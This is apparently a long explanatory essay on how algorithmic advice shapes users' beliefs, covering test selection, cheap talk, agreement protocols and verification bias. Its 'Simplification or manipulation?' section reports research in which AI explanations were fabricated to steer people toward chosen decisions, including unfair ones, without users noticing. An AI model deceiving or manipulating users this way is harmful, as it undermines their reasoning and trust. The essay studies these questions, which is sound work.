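Even an infinitely patient algorithm doesn't correct every wrong belief. If only three of ten tests can be run, it settles on the three most informative, and the doctor learns nothing about the other seven. In this model, wrong beliefs about those seven do no harm as long as the algorithm keeps choosing the tests, but they could start to matter if the doctor moved to a hospital without the algorithm.

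For a choice between two tests, there is a formula for the patience at which the algorithm switches to the more informative one. Let ΔI be the difference in their informativeness and ΔD the difference in their squared divergence. If ΔI is at least as large as ΔD, the more informative test wins at any level of patience. Otherwise there is exactly one switching point. For a doctor who keeps a fraction w of their error each time they use a test, it is

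δ* = (ΔD − ΔI) ÷ (ΔD − w² × ΔI)

In Noti and colleagues' example there is room for only one test. The strong test has a true weight of 1, but the doctor gives it −0.5, so they take a warning sign as reassurance. The weak test has a true weight of 0.4, and the doctor gives it 0.75. Then ΔI = 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and ΔD = 2.25 − 0.1225 = 2.1275. The switching point depends on how fast the doctor learns:

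| Error left after each use (w) | Switching point δ* | Expected number of patients at that patience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.605 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.671 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.890 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.987 | 78 |

An algorithm with a patience of 0.95 (an expected 20 patients) would teach the strong test to any of these doctors except the slowest, who would still read the warning sign backwards if they ever saw it.

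The number of cases left has a similar effect in a model of a different kind of help. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), each case is either AI-led or left to a person, who gains mastery by working independently. Over 30 cases, a policy that planned ahead and tracked the person's mastery earned 0.351 more than one that considered only the current case. It earned only 0.008 more than the best schedule fixed in advance, so nearly all the benefit came from planning ahead rather than from tracking mastery. Independent work was the best next step for everyone when 14 or 30 cases were left. With only one or five left, and no value placed on what came afterwards, people used to AI-led work did better to continue with it.

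### When the algorithm misjudges its user

So far we have assumed that the algorithm has the doctor's exact weights. A real algorithm would have to estimate them, and Noti and colleagues found that errors in the estimates matter only if they change which tests the algorithm shows. In the three-test example with a single patient, the algorithm would still correctly hide test 1 with any estimate of the doctor's weight for that test above 0.6.

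When an error does change the choice, the loss is limited. If the estimate of the doctor's weight is off by ε, the estimated value of a test is off by at most 2ε|a − h| + ε². Suppose the doctor gives test 3 a weight of 0.25, but the algorithm uses 0.15. It shows the test because the estimated gain is 0.0075, but the doctor's error goes up by 0.0125. If two tests differ in value by much more than these estimation errors, the algorithm still picks the right one, and if they are close, picking the wrong one does little harm.

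An error of ε about the true weight of a test changes its estimated value by 2ε|h|. If the doctor has the sign right, an equal error about the weight the doctor gives the test can matter considerably less. Misjudging how fast the doctor learns matters mainly for tests they badly misread, since they have little to learn about the others. Guan and colleagues found a similar tolerance for error in simulations of a related model, where errors of up to 50% in the algorithm's assumptions reduced performance by less than 20%.

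These guarantees cover the algorithm's objective, and a small loss on that objective can come with a large and permanent mistaken belief. Suppose the algorithm is choosing between the strong and the weak test, with a patience of 0.61 and a doctor who learns in one round. The strong test is only slightly better. If the algorithm wrongly assumes that the doctor keeps a fifth of their error after each use, it will choose the weak test, which is only 1% worse by its own discounted measure. But the doctor never learns that the strong test is a warning sign, and from the second patient on, their squared error is 1.0 instead of 0.16.

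Noti and Chen's study gives some indication of how well an algorithm can estimate what a user believes. They used 6,250 predictions by 250 people to train a policy that decides when to show a risk score. The policy had to identify when the score would be more accurate than a person's own estimate of the risk that a defendant would violate their release terms. In a new experiment, it was right 74.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a policy that gave advice at random. Participants with the trained policy had an average accuracy score of 0.781, compared with 0.825 for those with an artificial policy that was always right. The trained policy had access to each person's own estimate first, an advantage that an algorithm choosing tests would lack.

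In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained models to predict the decisions people make after seeing an AI recommendation and its explanation. Across four tasks, the models predicted 65% to 79% of these decisions correctly.

Both results come from models of people in general, whereas Noti and colleagues' algorithm needs the weights of one particular doctor, which may be much harder to estimate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people's ratings of AI responses were a poor guide to the weight each person gave to different features of a response. Adding individual weights to a model of the average person helped to predict how high someone's ratings would be, but made no detectable difference to predictions of which response they would rate higher. These weights describe tastes rather than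 beliefs about facts, but the estimation problem is much the same.

Designers may be able to avoid part of the problem. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) presents a method for systems in which a person and a machine share control, as in driving. The method estimates how much a person could learn in a given situation and does not require an explicit model of how assistance affects their learning.

The algorithm would also have to know how the user interprets its choices. The doctor in Noti and colleagues' paper never wonders why a test is missing from the selection. Guo and Spiess compare such naive users with sophisticated ones, who also draw conclusions from what the algorithm leaves out. They show that the best policy for sophisticated users can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones.

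### Does seeing a test teach its weight?

The model assumes that a doctor who keeps seeing a test will eventually learn its true weight, and that the doctor learns about each test separately. It also assumes that test results are independent. Guan and colleagues call this a "load-bearing assumption" because showing the same set of tests forever can be a very poor policy when results are correlated.

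Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that people learn this reliably. Bröder, Undorf and Gututui (2025), in *A combinatorial set of 3,125 cartoon characters based on five attributes*, had people estimate a number for cartoon animals that varied in species, clothing, hat, equipment and shoes, and showed them the correct number after each estimate. After five blocks of trials, the weights participants gave to these attributes were still far from the best ones. They did worse when the attributes that mattered were not the eye-catching ones. The experiment was too short to show whether people would eventually have learned the best weights.

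Wang, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*, asked 107 people to pick one of three cues, only one of which was useful, to predict an outcome. People were worse at learning how valid a cue was when the cues as a whole were inconsistent, which suggests that learning about one feature can depend on the others.

If the doctor's learning stops short of the correct weight, an algorithm may keep hiding the test even if it takes future patients into account. Suppose that with practice the doctor's weight for test 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.65 and stays there. The average loss per patient is then 0.35² = 0.1225 if the algorithm shows the test and 0.09 if it hides it, so it would hide the test even if it counted future patients as much as current ones. If the weight fell below 0.6, showing the test would reduce the average loss in the long run.

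The model also does not specify how the doctor learns, so it assumes they get usable feedback. If feedback is selective or absent, the doctor might learn very little from seeing a test result repeatedly.

The doctor may be able to learn more than the model allows, though. A doctor who gives test 1 a weight of 0.8 should expect a squared error of at least 0.64 when they can't see its result. Their actual squared error is 0.09. If they tracked their prediction errors, they could conclude that test 1 matters much less than they thought. So this state isn't quite a self-confirming equilibrium, because the data indirectly contradict the belief.

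The doctor who reads the strong test backwards has no such clue, because the size of the error doesn't show which way the test points. They expect a squared error of at least 0.25 without it and get 1.0, which they can attribute to other causes.

### Simplification or manipulation?

An algorithm that hides a test because the doctor would misread it is adapting to the doctor's limitations. Designers often adapt to users in this way. Noti and colleagues point out that many weather apps show humidity, which people generally know how to interpret, instead of the dew point, which is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel. But choosing what people see based on their mistakes can also look like manipulation.

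Noti and colleagues say there is no formal distinction between the two and that our reaction depends on the context. They find it reasonable for an algorithm to introduce a doctor to a new blood test, but object if its choices lead a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives. These examples differ in how much harm the behaviour would do, but a low-stakes choice could presumably still be manipulative.

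Other definitions depend on how the influence works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. By that standard, hiding test 1 is manipulation if the doctor doesn't know that the selection is based on their mistakes, even if it improves their diagnoses. Telling them would make it much more acceptable.

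*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation more narrowly, as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Hiding a test is a borderline case under this definition. The results the doctor sees are genuine, and the doctor is free to reason about them, but the algorithm works around a flaw in the doctor's reasoning without giving them a chance to fix it.

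In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose deliberately simplifying an AI signal by merging its possible values into a few categories, with boundaries chosen to account for people's biases. A loan officer might see "medium risk" instead of "34% risk of default", which is less informative but still true.

In their experiments, Li and Yin used their models of human behaviour to rewrite the explanations that accompanied AI recommendations, which supposedly showed how much each feature had contributed. They started from random numbers and adjusted them until the model predicted that users would make the decision the researchers wanted. The only constraint was that the explanation had to support the AI's recommendation, so it no longer described how the AI had reached it.

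When Li and Yin aimed for accurate decisions, these invented explanations improved people's accuracy in three of four tasks, compared with standard explanations. When Li and Yin aimed for biased decisions, the explanations led people to treat groups less fairly, for example when predicting which defendants would reoffend. Participants did not rate the invented explanations as less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones in either case. Users are therefore unlikely to notice when someone has tailored advice to their weaknesses, or to tell whether the purpose is good.

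Being open about the selection would also help correct the misbelief. Suppose the doctor learns that the algorithm leaves out test 1 because, for this patient, they would do worse with it than without it. If they know they are right about the test's direction, they can work out that its true weight is less than half the 0.8 they give it, so below 0.4. If they lowered their weight to 0.4, their error with all three tests would be 0.0125 for the next patient, and there would be no reason to leave any out.

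## How much can a user learn from the recommendation alone?

A doctor who learns why an algorithm left out a test can work out that they overrate the test, but most advice comes without reasons. A user who gets only a recommendation, and never finds out how the case turned out, has to infer their mistakes from the recommendation. How much they can learn depends on what the recommendation leaves out and what they assume about its source.

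### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose a doctor uses two test results, each either +1 or −1, to decide whether to treat a patient. The true benefit of treatment is 0.3 times the first result plus 0.2 times the second. The doctor believes the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. An algorithm uses the true weights and recommends treatment whenever the sum is positive.

| First test | Second test | True benefit | Doctor's estimate | Algorithm's advice | Doctor's own choice |
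|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Treat | Treat |
| +1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Treat | Treat |
| −1 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Don't treat | Don't treat |

The doctor's own judgment matches the algorithm's recommendation for every possible patient. The doctor thinks the first test matters nine times as much as the second, when it matters only one and a half times as much, and seeing more recommendations will never correct that belief. The doctor can learn from them only that the first weight is positive and larger in magnitude than the second. Weights of 0.3 and −0.2 would produce the same four recommendations, so the doctor can't even tell from them whether a positive second result is a good or a bad sign.

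Both sets of weights lead to the same recommendations, so a hundred agreements in a row are no evidence for the doctor's weights over the true ones, though the doctor may well take them as evidence.

So far the doctor's wrong belief has done no harm, because every decision is right. Now suppose the drug turns out to have side effects, and treatment is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds 0.15. Patients with a positive first test and a negative second one should no longer get the drug, since their benefit is 0.1. But the doctor believes their benefit is 0.8 and would keep treating them.

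If the algorithm is still in use, its advice for these patients changes to "don't treat", which is the doctor's first sign of the error. But the doctor learns little from it. If they accept the advice, they can conclude only that the first weight exceeds the second by no more than 0.15, which would also be true of weights of 0.9 and 0.8. A doctor who expects a benefit of 0.8 may instead decide that the algorithm is wrong.

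If the algorithm had reported exact benefits, the doctor could have worked out its weights after two patients. If it gives a benefit of 0.5 for a patient with two positive tests and 0.1 for one with a positive and a negative, the weights add up to 0.5 and differ by 0.1, so they must be 0.3 and 0.2. Seeing outcomes would also help, because the doctor would expect an average benefit of 0.8 among patients with a positive and a negative test but see 0.1.

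### When the adviser has other goals

An exact figure is useful only if the user can believe it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how differing goals limit what an adviser can credibly communicate. Economists call their setting *cheap talk* because the adviser can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it.

Suppose a vendor's algorithm scores loan applicants from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely. The loan officer wants to lend each applicant a share of the requested sum equal to the true score. The vendor earns a commission and wants the share to be 0.1 higher. If the officer took the scores at face value, the vendor would inflate them by 0.1. The officer would learn to expect this and subtract 0.1, and the vendor would then inflate the scores further.

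If both sides' losses grow with the square of the distance from the share they want, the most informative stable arrangement has just two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The officer responds by lending the average share for the band, 0.15 or 0.65. For an applicant at exactly 0.3, the vendor wants a share of 0.4, halfway between those two shares, so it has no reason to misreport the band. If the vendor wanted only 0.01 more than the officer, up to seven bands would be possible. With a difference of 0.25 or more, the officer learns nothing from the advice.

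Software can be easier to trust than a human adviser in this respect. A vendor that has to fix its scoring rule in advance and let outsiders audit it can't quietly inflate the scores.

### Agreement without shared knowledge

Honest and exact forecasts can also leave out information needed to find the answer. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. The user sees one, the algorithm sees the other through a camera, and each forecasts whether the coins match. Each would put the chance at 50% whether the coin they saw was heads or tails, so neither learns anything from the other's forecast. They can keep exchanging forecasts forever and stay at 50%, even though sharing what they saw would give them the answer.

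Research on such exchanges began with Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same prior beliefs but see different evidence. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two people can get to that point by taking turns stating their probabilities. Each statement rules out the situations in which the speaker would have said something else. If there are finitely many possible situations, the statements eventually stop ruling any out, and the two people then agree.

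They may not agree on the probability they would have reached by sharing their evidence, as the coins show. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If both coins land heads 51% of the time, a user who sees heads forecasts a match with probability 51%, and one who sees tails forecasts 49%. The forecast reveals how the user's coin landed, so whoever hears it knows whether the coins match. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point with slightly unfair dice.

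This result relies on exact forecasts, though. If the user and the algorithm round to the nearest 5%, both are back at 50% and learn nothing. The same happens if the algorithm only recommends whether to bet on a match, and recommends betting only when the chance is above 60%. Failures that are rare with exact probabilities may therefore be common with recommendations.

Two parties can also agree before they have finished learning from each other. In *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), two rational people both put the probability of an event at 1/4, repeat that estimate, and then both change it to 3/4. Here is a smaller version of the example, using records of 80 past patients. A doctor's examination has three possible findings, and an algorithm's scan has three possible readings. The table shows how many patients with each combination were ill.

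| Doctor's finding | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 12 | No patients | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | No patients | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| 3 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | No patients |

A new patient has finding 1 and reading A. Of the 36 past patients with finding 1, nine were ill, so the doctor forecasts 25%. The other two findings would also have led to 25%, so nobody could infer the finding from the doctor's forecast. The algorithm's forecast is 25% too, because nine of the 36 patients with reading A were ill. But it would have been 100% for reading B and 0% for reading C, so the doctor can conclude that the reading was A. Nine of the 12 patients with both finding 1 and reading A were ill, so the doctor should raise their estimate to 75%.

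A real doctor who says 25% and gets 25% back from the algorithm would probably take the match as confirmation and stop there. The online reviewer notes that this kind of agreement requires each side to work out what the other must have seen, rather than haggle towards a compromise, and that people are likely to get stuck. The reviewer therefore recommends sharing the observations themselves.

### Agreement protocols for people and models

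The agreement theorems assume perfectly rational people with the same prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these assumptions with a condition that real people might meet. In its protocol, a model and a doctor take turns predicting the outcome of a case until their predictions are close enough, and then both learn the actual outcome. The next day they discuss another case.

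The condition is called *conversation calibration*. On the days when the doctor had just said 40% and the model replied 30%, the event should have happened 30% of the time. The same should hold for every other pair of numbers at every stage of the conversation, and for the doctor's replies to the model. A rational person with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model meet it.

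If both sides are calibrated in this way, then over enough days they come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most

1 ÷ (ε² × δ)

rounds of conversation. For agreement to within 0.1 on 90% of days, that is 1,000 rounds. This is an upper limit, and longer conversations bring larger gains in accuracy. The doctor and the model can also exchange only the action that each thinks best. They then need at most 1 ÷ (ε × δ) rounds, or 100 in this example, until each regards the other's choice as at most 0.1 worse than their own.

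The protocol can therefore achieve a lot with recommendations alone, but only for users whose beliefs are already partly right. The doctor who weights the two tests at 0.9 and 0.1 does not meet this condition. If all four kinds of patient are equally common, this doctor expects an average benefit of 0.9 among the patients they treat, but the true average is 0.3. The doctor would first have to correct this error using outcomes, which the protocol provides for every case. Lenders and doctors who see outcomes only when they act don't have that advantage.

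Calibration doesn't solve the coin problem either. Forecasts of 50% are perfectly calibrated there, so the conversation ends immediately and neither side gains anything.

### Learning from a black box

So far the user has known how the algorithm turns evidence into advice, but few real users do. In *Learning from a Black Box*, Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022) ask how someone could reasonably respond to a recommendation if they know only that its source is meant to help.

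Bayes' rule is hard to apply here. The loan officer who doubled their odds after a refusal had assumed that a refusal was twice as likely if 40% of seasonal workers default as if 10% do. A user who can't see inside the algorithm has no basis for such a figure. Ke and colleagues add that the most informative recommendations are often ones the user would never expect. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which many experts at first thought was a mistake but later admired.

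They propose the *contraction rule* instead. The user picks one belief that would justify the recommendation and moves part of the way towards it:

new belief = ε × old belief + (1 − ε) × representative belief

Here ε is the weight the user keeps on their old belief, so a low ε means high trust. Both ε and the representative belief can differ between recommendations.

The loan officer gave the 40% figure a probability of 80%, and would need to bring this below one third before lending to seasonal workers made sense. Suppose independent algorithms, one after another, recommend approving these workers. The officer treats each recommendation as representing a probability of 20%, and keeps a weight of 0.7 on their previous belief. The first recommendation lowers the probability from 80% to 62%, and the fifth brings it to 30%, so the officer starts lending.

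Ke and colleagues derive the contraction rule from two requirements. First, if one person favours an option more strongly than another does, this should still be true after both hear the same recommendation. Second, someone who keeps hearing the same recommendation from independent sources of equal quality should eventually accept it. The contraction rule is the only one that meets both requirements, provided there are at least three possible states of the world and a wide enough range of options.

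A user who follows the rule may end up far from the truth. If every algorithm recommends refusal, and the officer interprets that recommendation as a probability of 90%, their belief will approach 90% whether or not the algorithms are right. The final belief depends on how the officer interprets the advice, and the rule includes no step for checking that interpretation against the facts.

Users can't tell which option is better from mixed advice either. Suppose recommendations for options A and B alternate. One person moves 70% of the way towards certainty in A whenever they hear A, but only 30% of the way towards certainty in B when they hear B. Another person does the reverse. In the long run, the first person's belief in A swings between 62% and 89%, and the second person's between 11% and 38%. They hear the same advice and may start with the same belief, but they end up permanently favouring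 different options.

### How people respond to a bare verdict

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested how people change their beliefs when they don't know how the advice they receive is generated. They showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then received advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. They had the best chance of earning a $6 bonus if they reported their beliefs honestly. After removing 68 rounds in which time ran out, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

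About half of the participants were told nothing about the AI. The others were told that it was right about 76% of the time, and saw with every recommendation that it correctly identified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21.

People who were already nearly sure hardly reacted to a verdict that agreed with them. When they had put the probability of "over 21" at 90% or more and the AI chose "over 21", their answers changed by less than one percentage point on average. They moved much further when the verdict contradicted them. The average answer rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after an "over 21" verdict among those who had answered 10% or less, and fell from 97.6% to 77.6% after an "under 21" verdict among those who had answered 90% or more. People who had answered within ten points of 50% moved by only about eight points when the AI disagreed with them.

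Bayes' rule implies nearly the opposite. The AI chose "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so this verdict should multiply a participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75. A participant who started at 2.5% should move to only 6.6%, while one who started at 45% should move to 69%. This calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's own. Perhaps participants who had given extreme answers were less sure than those answers suggested, and looked again when the AI disagreed.

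The contraction rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the pooled data, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. In the best fit, people gave their old belief a weight of about 0.7 and treated "over 21" as a probability of 85%. But the rule implies that someone who is 95% sure becomes less sure when the AI agrees with them, which didn't happen.

A simpler rule with one adjustable number avoids this problem and fits about equally well. Under this rule, people keep their belief if it already agrees with the verdict, and otherwise move it 56% of the way to 50%. However, the best-fitting rule varied between participants. When Kovach and colleagues compared these three rules for each participant, the flexible version of Bayes' rule fit best for 38% of them.

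If people follow the simpler rule, a verdict that disagrees with their view of a case can make them doubt it but can't persuade them of the opposite view, and a verdict that agrees with them has no effect. In the experiment, 78.6% of answers stayed the same after the advice. Information about the AI's accuracy made little difference to how people updated their views.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people learn a skill from recommendations. The AI was more accurate than 98.4% of participants were in their first answers, so its verdicts could have helped them judge faces better. But participants' first answers averaged 62% accuracy and did not clearly improve over the 160 rounds.

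Participants never found out anyone's true age, so when the AI disagreed with them, they couldn't tell which estimate was right. The median session also lasted only 40 minutes, which may be too short for them to get better at judging ages. Kovach and colleagues suggest adding feedback in future experiments, which would show whether the lack of it kept participants from learning.

### How an accurate forecast can mislead a rational user

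Other users have a specific but wrong idea of how an algorithm produces its advice. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that one such mistake can leave even a perfectly rational user worse off with an accurate forecast than without it.

Suppose a model forecasts that a cancer patient has two months to live. The model doesn't use treatment as an input, so it predicts what happens to similar patients under past treatment practices, and the doctor has to know what those practices were to interpret the forecast. A doctor who thinks the past patients had hardly any treatment might conclude that heavy treatment could help, while one who thinks they had the heaviest treatment available would see the same forecast as a reason to spare this patient the side effects.

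Nyberg and colleagues divide the doctor's reasoning into two steps. The doctor starts with beliefs about past patients, the treatment they received and how well it works. In the first step, the doctor sees the forecast, considers which combinations of these facts would have produced a model that makes that forecast, and updates all the beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the second step, the doctor uses the updated belief about the treatment's effect to choose a treatment. The researchers then compare the patient's outcome with what the same doctor would have achieved without the forecast.

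In their simulation, survival in months is

12 − 0.1 × body weight + effect × dose

plus a little random variation. The true effect is one month per unit of the drug. Past patients received one unit for every 8 kg of body weight, plus two more on average. A patient weighing 80 kg therefore got about 12 units and lived 16 months. The doctor can now give either 10 or 20 units, and chooses 20 only if it would add more than five months. It would really add ten.

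Suppose the doctor is certain about past doses and knows everything else except the drug's effect. The model correctly forecasts that an 80 kg patient will live 16 months. Without the drug, such a patient would live four months, so the doctor attributes the other 12 to treatment. If the doctor knows that the average dose was 12 units, they correctly infer an effect of one month per unit.

But suppose they think the average dose was 30 units. They then calculate an effect of 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 months per unit. Ten extra units would add only four months, so they give the lower dose and the patient loses ten months of life. If this doctor had originally believed the correct effect, they would have given the right dose without the forecast.

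The forecast shows only the product of the dose and its effect, so 30 units that add 0.4 months each look the same as 12 units that add one month each. The forecast can therefore help a doctor who is wrong only about the effect. A doctor who knows the past doses but thinks each unit adds 0.3 months would give the lower dose without the forecast. The forecast corrects their belief to one month per unit, and they give the higher dose.

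In the full simulation, the doctor can be uncertain about several quantities at once. Nyberg and colleagues shifted one of the doctor's beliefs at a time and ran each version 50 times, with a model trained on 1,000 simulated past patients. Forecasts corrected a wide range of wrong beliefs about the treatment's effect. When the doctor was wrong about past doses, forecasts could make outcomes worse than they were without them. With a slightly misspecified model, forecasts could also do harm when the doctor was moderately wrong about past patients' body weights.

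The doctor already reasons perfectly from a false starting point, so more careful reasoning would not protect them. Real doctors don't update their beliefs so exactly, and the simulation does not show how often they hold the kind of wrong belief that causes harm.

Nyberg and colleagues also model only one interaction, so they don't show whether the harm would last. In their simulation it probably would not. The doctor who believes in 30 units and an effect of 0.4 would expect a forecast of 15 months for a 100 kg patient but would get 16.5. The mistake would show even faster in patients' outcomes. The doctor would expect an 80 kg patient given 10 units to live eight months, but the patient would live about 14.

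The error could last indefinitely if the average past dose was the same for patients of every weight and the doctor never saw outcomes. However many forecasts the doctor read, they would learn only the product of dose and effect. In another example, Nyberg and colleagues show that the same perfectly calibrated forecasts can fit both a treatment that helps and one that harms. A note in the model's documentation giving the average past dose would be enough to tell the two treatments apart.

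## Can a user find out whether the algorithm is better than they are?

A user who doesn't know how an algorithm works could still learn how far to trust it by tracking how often it is right. Whether this works depends on which predictions they can check. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analyse this problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, where a user supervises an algorithm on a long series of high-stakes decisions.

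### Checking only the cases where the user acts

Suppose a doctor decides for each patient whether to take a biopsy. Ten percent of the patients have cancer, and a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. The doctor's own judgment is right for 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of patients without it, and the doctor knows this. The algorithm is right 90% of the time, but the doctor knows only that it is right either 90% or 70% of the time.

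When the doctor and the algorithm disagree, the doctor has to choose between them. With these numbers, the doctor follows the algorithm if they think it is probably the better of the two, and otherwise follows their own judgment. (With other numbers there can be a middle range of trust, in which the doctor takes a biopsy only if both suspect cancer, or whenever either does.)

A biopsy shows whether the algorithm's prediction was right, and the doctor updates their belief by Bayes' rule. A correct prediction multiplies the odds that the algorithm is better by 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.29, and a wrong one multiplies them by 10 ÷ 30, or one third. Without a biopsy, the doctor doesn't learn whether the prediction was right, so their belief stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this *verification bias*. Because the stakes are high, the doctor makes the best choice for each patient and never takes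 a biopsy just to test the algorithm.

A doctor always learns whether the algorithm is better if they record its predictions but ignore them when deciding. The doctor then takes a biopsy whenever they suspect cancer themselves, which checks both "cancer" and "no cancer" predictions. The algorithm is right for about 90 of every 100 patients checked, which multiplies the odds that it is better than the doctor by more than 100,000.

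A doctor who always obeys the algorithm can instead come to doubt that it is better than they are. Suppose ten out of 100 patients have cancer, and the algorithm flags nine of them along with nine of the 90 healthy patients. The doctor takes 18 biopsies, and half of them find nothing. The doctor doesn't count the 81 healthy patients the algorithm correctly cleared. Based on the biopsies alone, the doctor's odds that the algorithm is better fall by a factor of about 2,000, even though it was right about 90 of the 100 patients.

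For an obedient user, the average change per case in the logarithm of the odds is

p × a × ln(a₁ ÷ a₂) + (1 − p) × f × ln(f₁ ÷ f₂)

Here p is the share of cases that need action, a is the share of those cases that the algorithm flags, and f is its rate of false alarms. The subscript 1 stands for the better algorithm and 2 for the worse one. The user comes to trust the algorithm if the sum is positive and to distrust it if the sum is negative. In this example, the sum for the better algorithm is negative when p is below 33%, and the sum for the worse one is positive when p is above 65%. An obedient user learns the truth when p is between these limits.

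### Hesitating forever

The doctor in the full model neither ignores the algorithm nor always obeys it. They switch between the two as their belief changes. Here is one possible run, starting from a 75% belief that the algorithm is better:

| Biopsy | Doctor follows | Algorithm's prediction | Result | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algorithm | Cancer | Cancer | 79% |
| 2 | Algorithm | Cancer | No cancer | 56% |
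| 3 | Algorithm | Cancer | No cancer | 30% |
| 4 | Own judgment | No cancer | No cancer | 36% |
| 5 | Own judgment | Cancer | Cancer | 41% |
| 6 | Own judgment | No cancer | No cancer | 48% |
| 7 | Own judgment | No cancer | No cancer | 54% |
| 8 | Algorithm | Cancer | No cancer | 28% |

After two false alarms, the doctor goes back to their own judgment. They now take biopsies from patients the algorithm would have cleared, find that it is usually right about them, and start to trust it again. But once they trust it, they biopsy only the patients it flags. Half of those alarms are false, so the trust doesn't last. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that this cycle never ends, so the doctor continues to regularly overrule a better algorithm.

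This doctor seems to have algorithm aversion but doesn't dislike algorithms. In ESMT Berlin's press release about the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, de Véricourt says that mistrust may not be the only reason people systematically override algorithms.

### Wrongly deciding that the algorithm is better

If most cases need action, the user can make the opposite mistake. Suppose 80% of loan applicants would repay, and the lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. The loan officer judges 80% of applicants correctly, and the algorithm judges only 70% correctly.

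If the officer follows the algorithm for 100 applicants, they approve 62 loans, of which 56 are repaid and six default. This looks like a good record, and it raises the odds that the algorithm is better about 1,800-fold. But the officer never finds out that 24 of the 38 rejected applicants would have repaid.

An officer who relies on their own judgment would check the algorithm on people it recommended refusing, and would find it wrong about 30% of the time. So an officer's initial scepticism or trust tends to grow. In this example, an officer who is initially 75% sure the algorithm is better has at least a two in three chance of following it forever. One who is initially 25% sure has at most a one in three chance of ever relying on it.

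The doctor's initial belief has no such lasting effect, because their trust keeps returning to the middle from either side. With the same accuracy figures throughout, and a break-even point equal to the share of cases that need action, the long-run results are:

| Share of cases that need action | If the algorithm is better | If the algorithm is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | The user hesitates forever | The user correctly rejects it |
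| 33% to 65% | The user correctly adopts it | The user correctly rejects it |
| Above 65% | The user correctly adopts it | The user may wrongly adopt it |

### What mistrust changes

Users may also give the algorithm less weight than their belief about its quality justifies. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that this doesn't change the long-run results, as long as users would still follow an algorithm they knew to be better and overrule one they knew to be worse. It only changes how much trust users need before they start following the algorithm.

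Mistrust has a larger effect if it influences how the user learns. Suppose the doctor counts each of the algorithm's errors as several. If they count each one more than about 2.06 times, they reject the better algorithm for good rather than just hesitating.

The loan officer may benefit from some mistrust. If they count each error as about 2.14 errors, they are certain to reject the worse algorithm eventually. But any weight above 2.06 also creates a risk of permanently rejecting a better one, so this officer can't rule out both mistakes with any fixed amount of mistrust.

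### The evidence in unchecked cases

The unchecked cases here provide evidence about the algorithm, unlike the seasonal workers refused by the loan officer in the earlier example, who provided no evidence about default rates. In the biopsy example, the better algorithm clears 82% of patients and the worse one clears 66%. For each cleared patient, the user should therefore multiply the odds that the algorithm is better by about 1.24, even if nobody ever learns whether that patient had cancer. Over 100 patients, this evidence outweighs the false alarms.

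De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that a user who takes full account of the evidence from unchecked cases always learns which kind of algorithm they have. Partial use of this evidence can be enough, since the doctor would escape the cycle by giving unchecked cases at least 43% of their proper weight. Selective feedback therefore causes these failures only when the user also mistakenly treats an unchecked case as no evidence.

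The mistake is understandable, because the doctor can use the unchecked cases only if they know how common cancer is among their patients and how often each kind of algorithm would raise an alarm. To learn from how often the algorithm agrees with them, they also need to know their own accuracy, which many people overestimate.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

The doctor correctly assumes that the algorithm is equally accurate for every kind of patient, and is unsure only how accurate it is. People who use a general-purpose AI system, however, have to judge it across many kinds of task, and they may start with wrong assumptions about how its performance varies.

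Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested the idea that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks as humans. They call this *human projection*. In their model, someone judges an AI by a single level of ability, and expects its success rate to rise with ability and fall with the difficulty of the task. They estimate that difficulty as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

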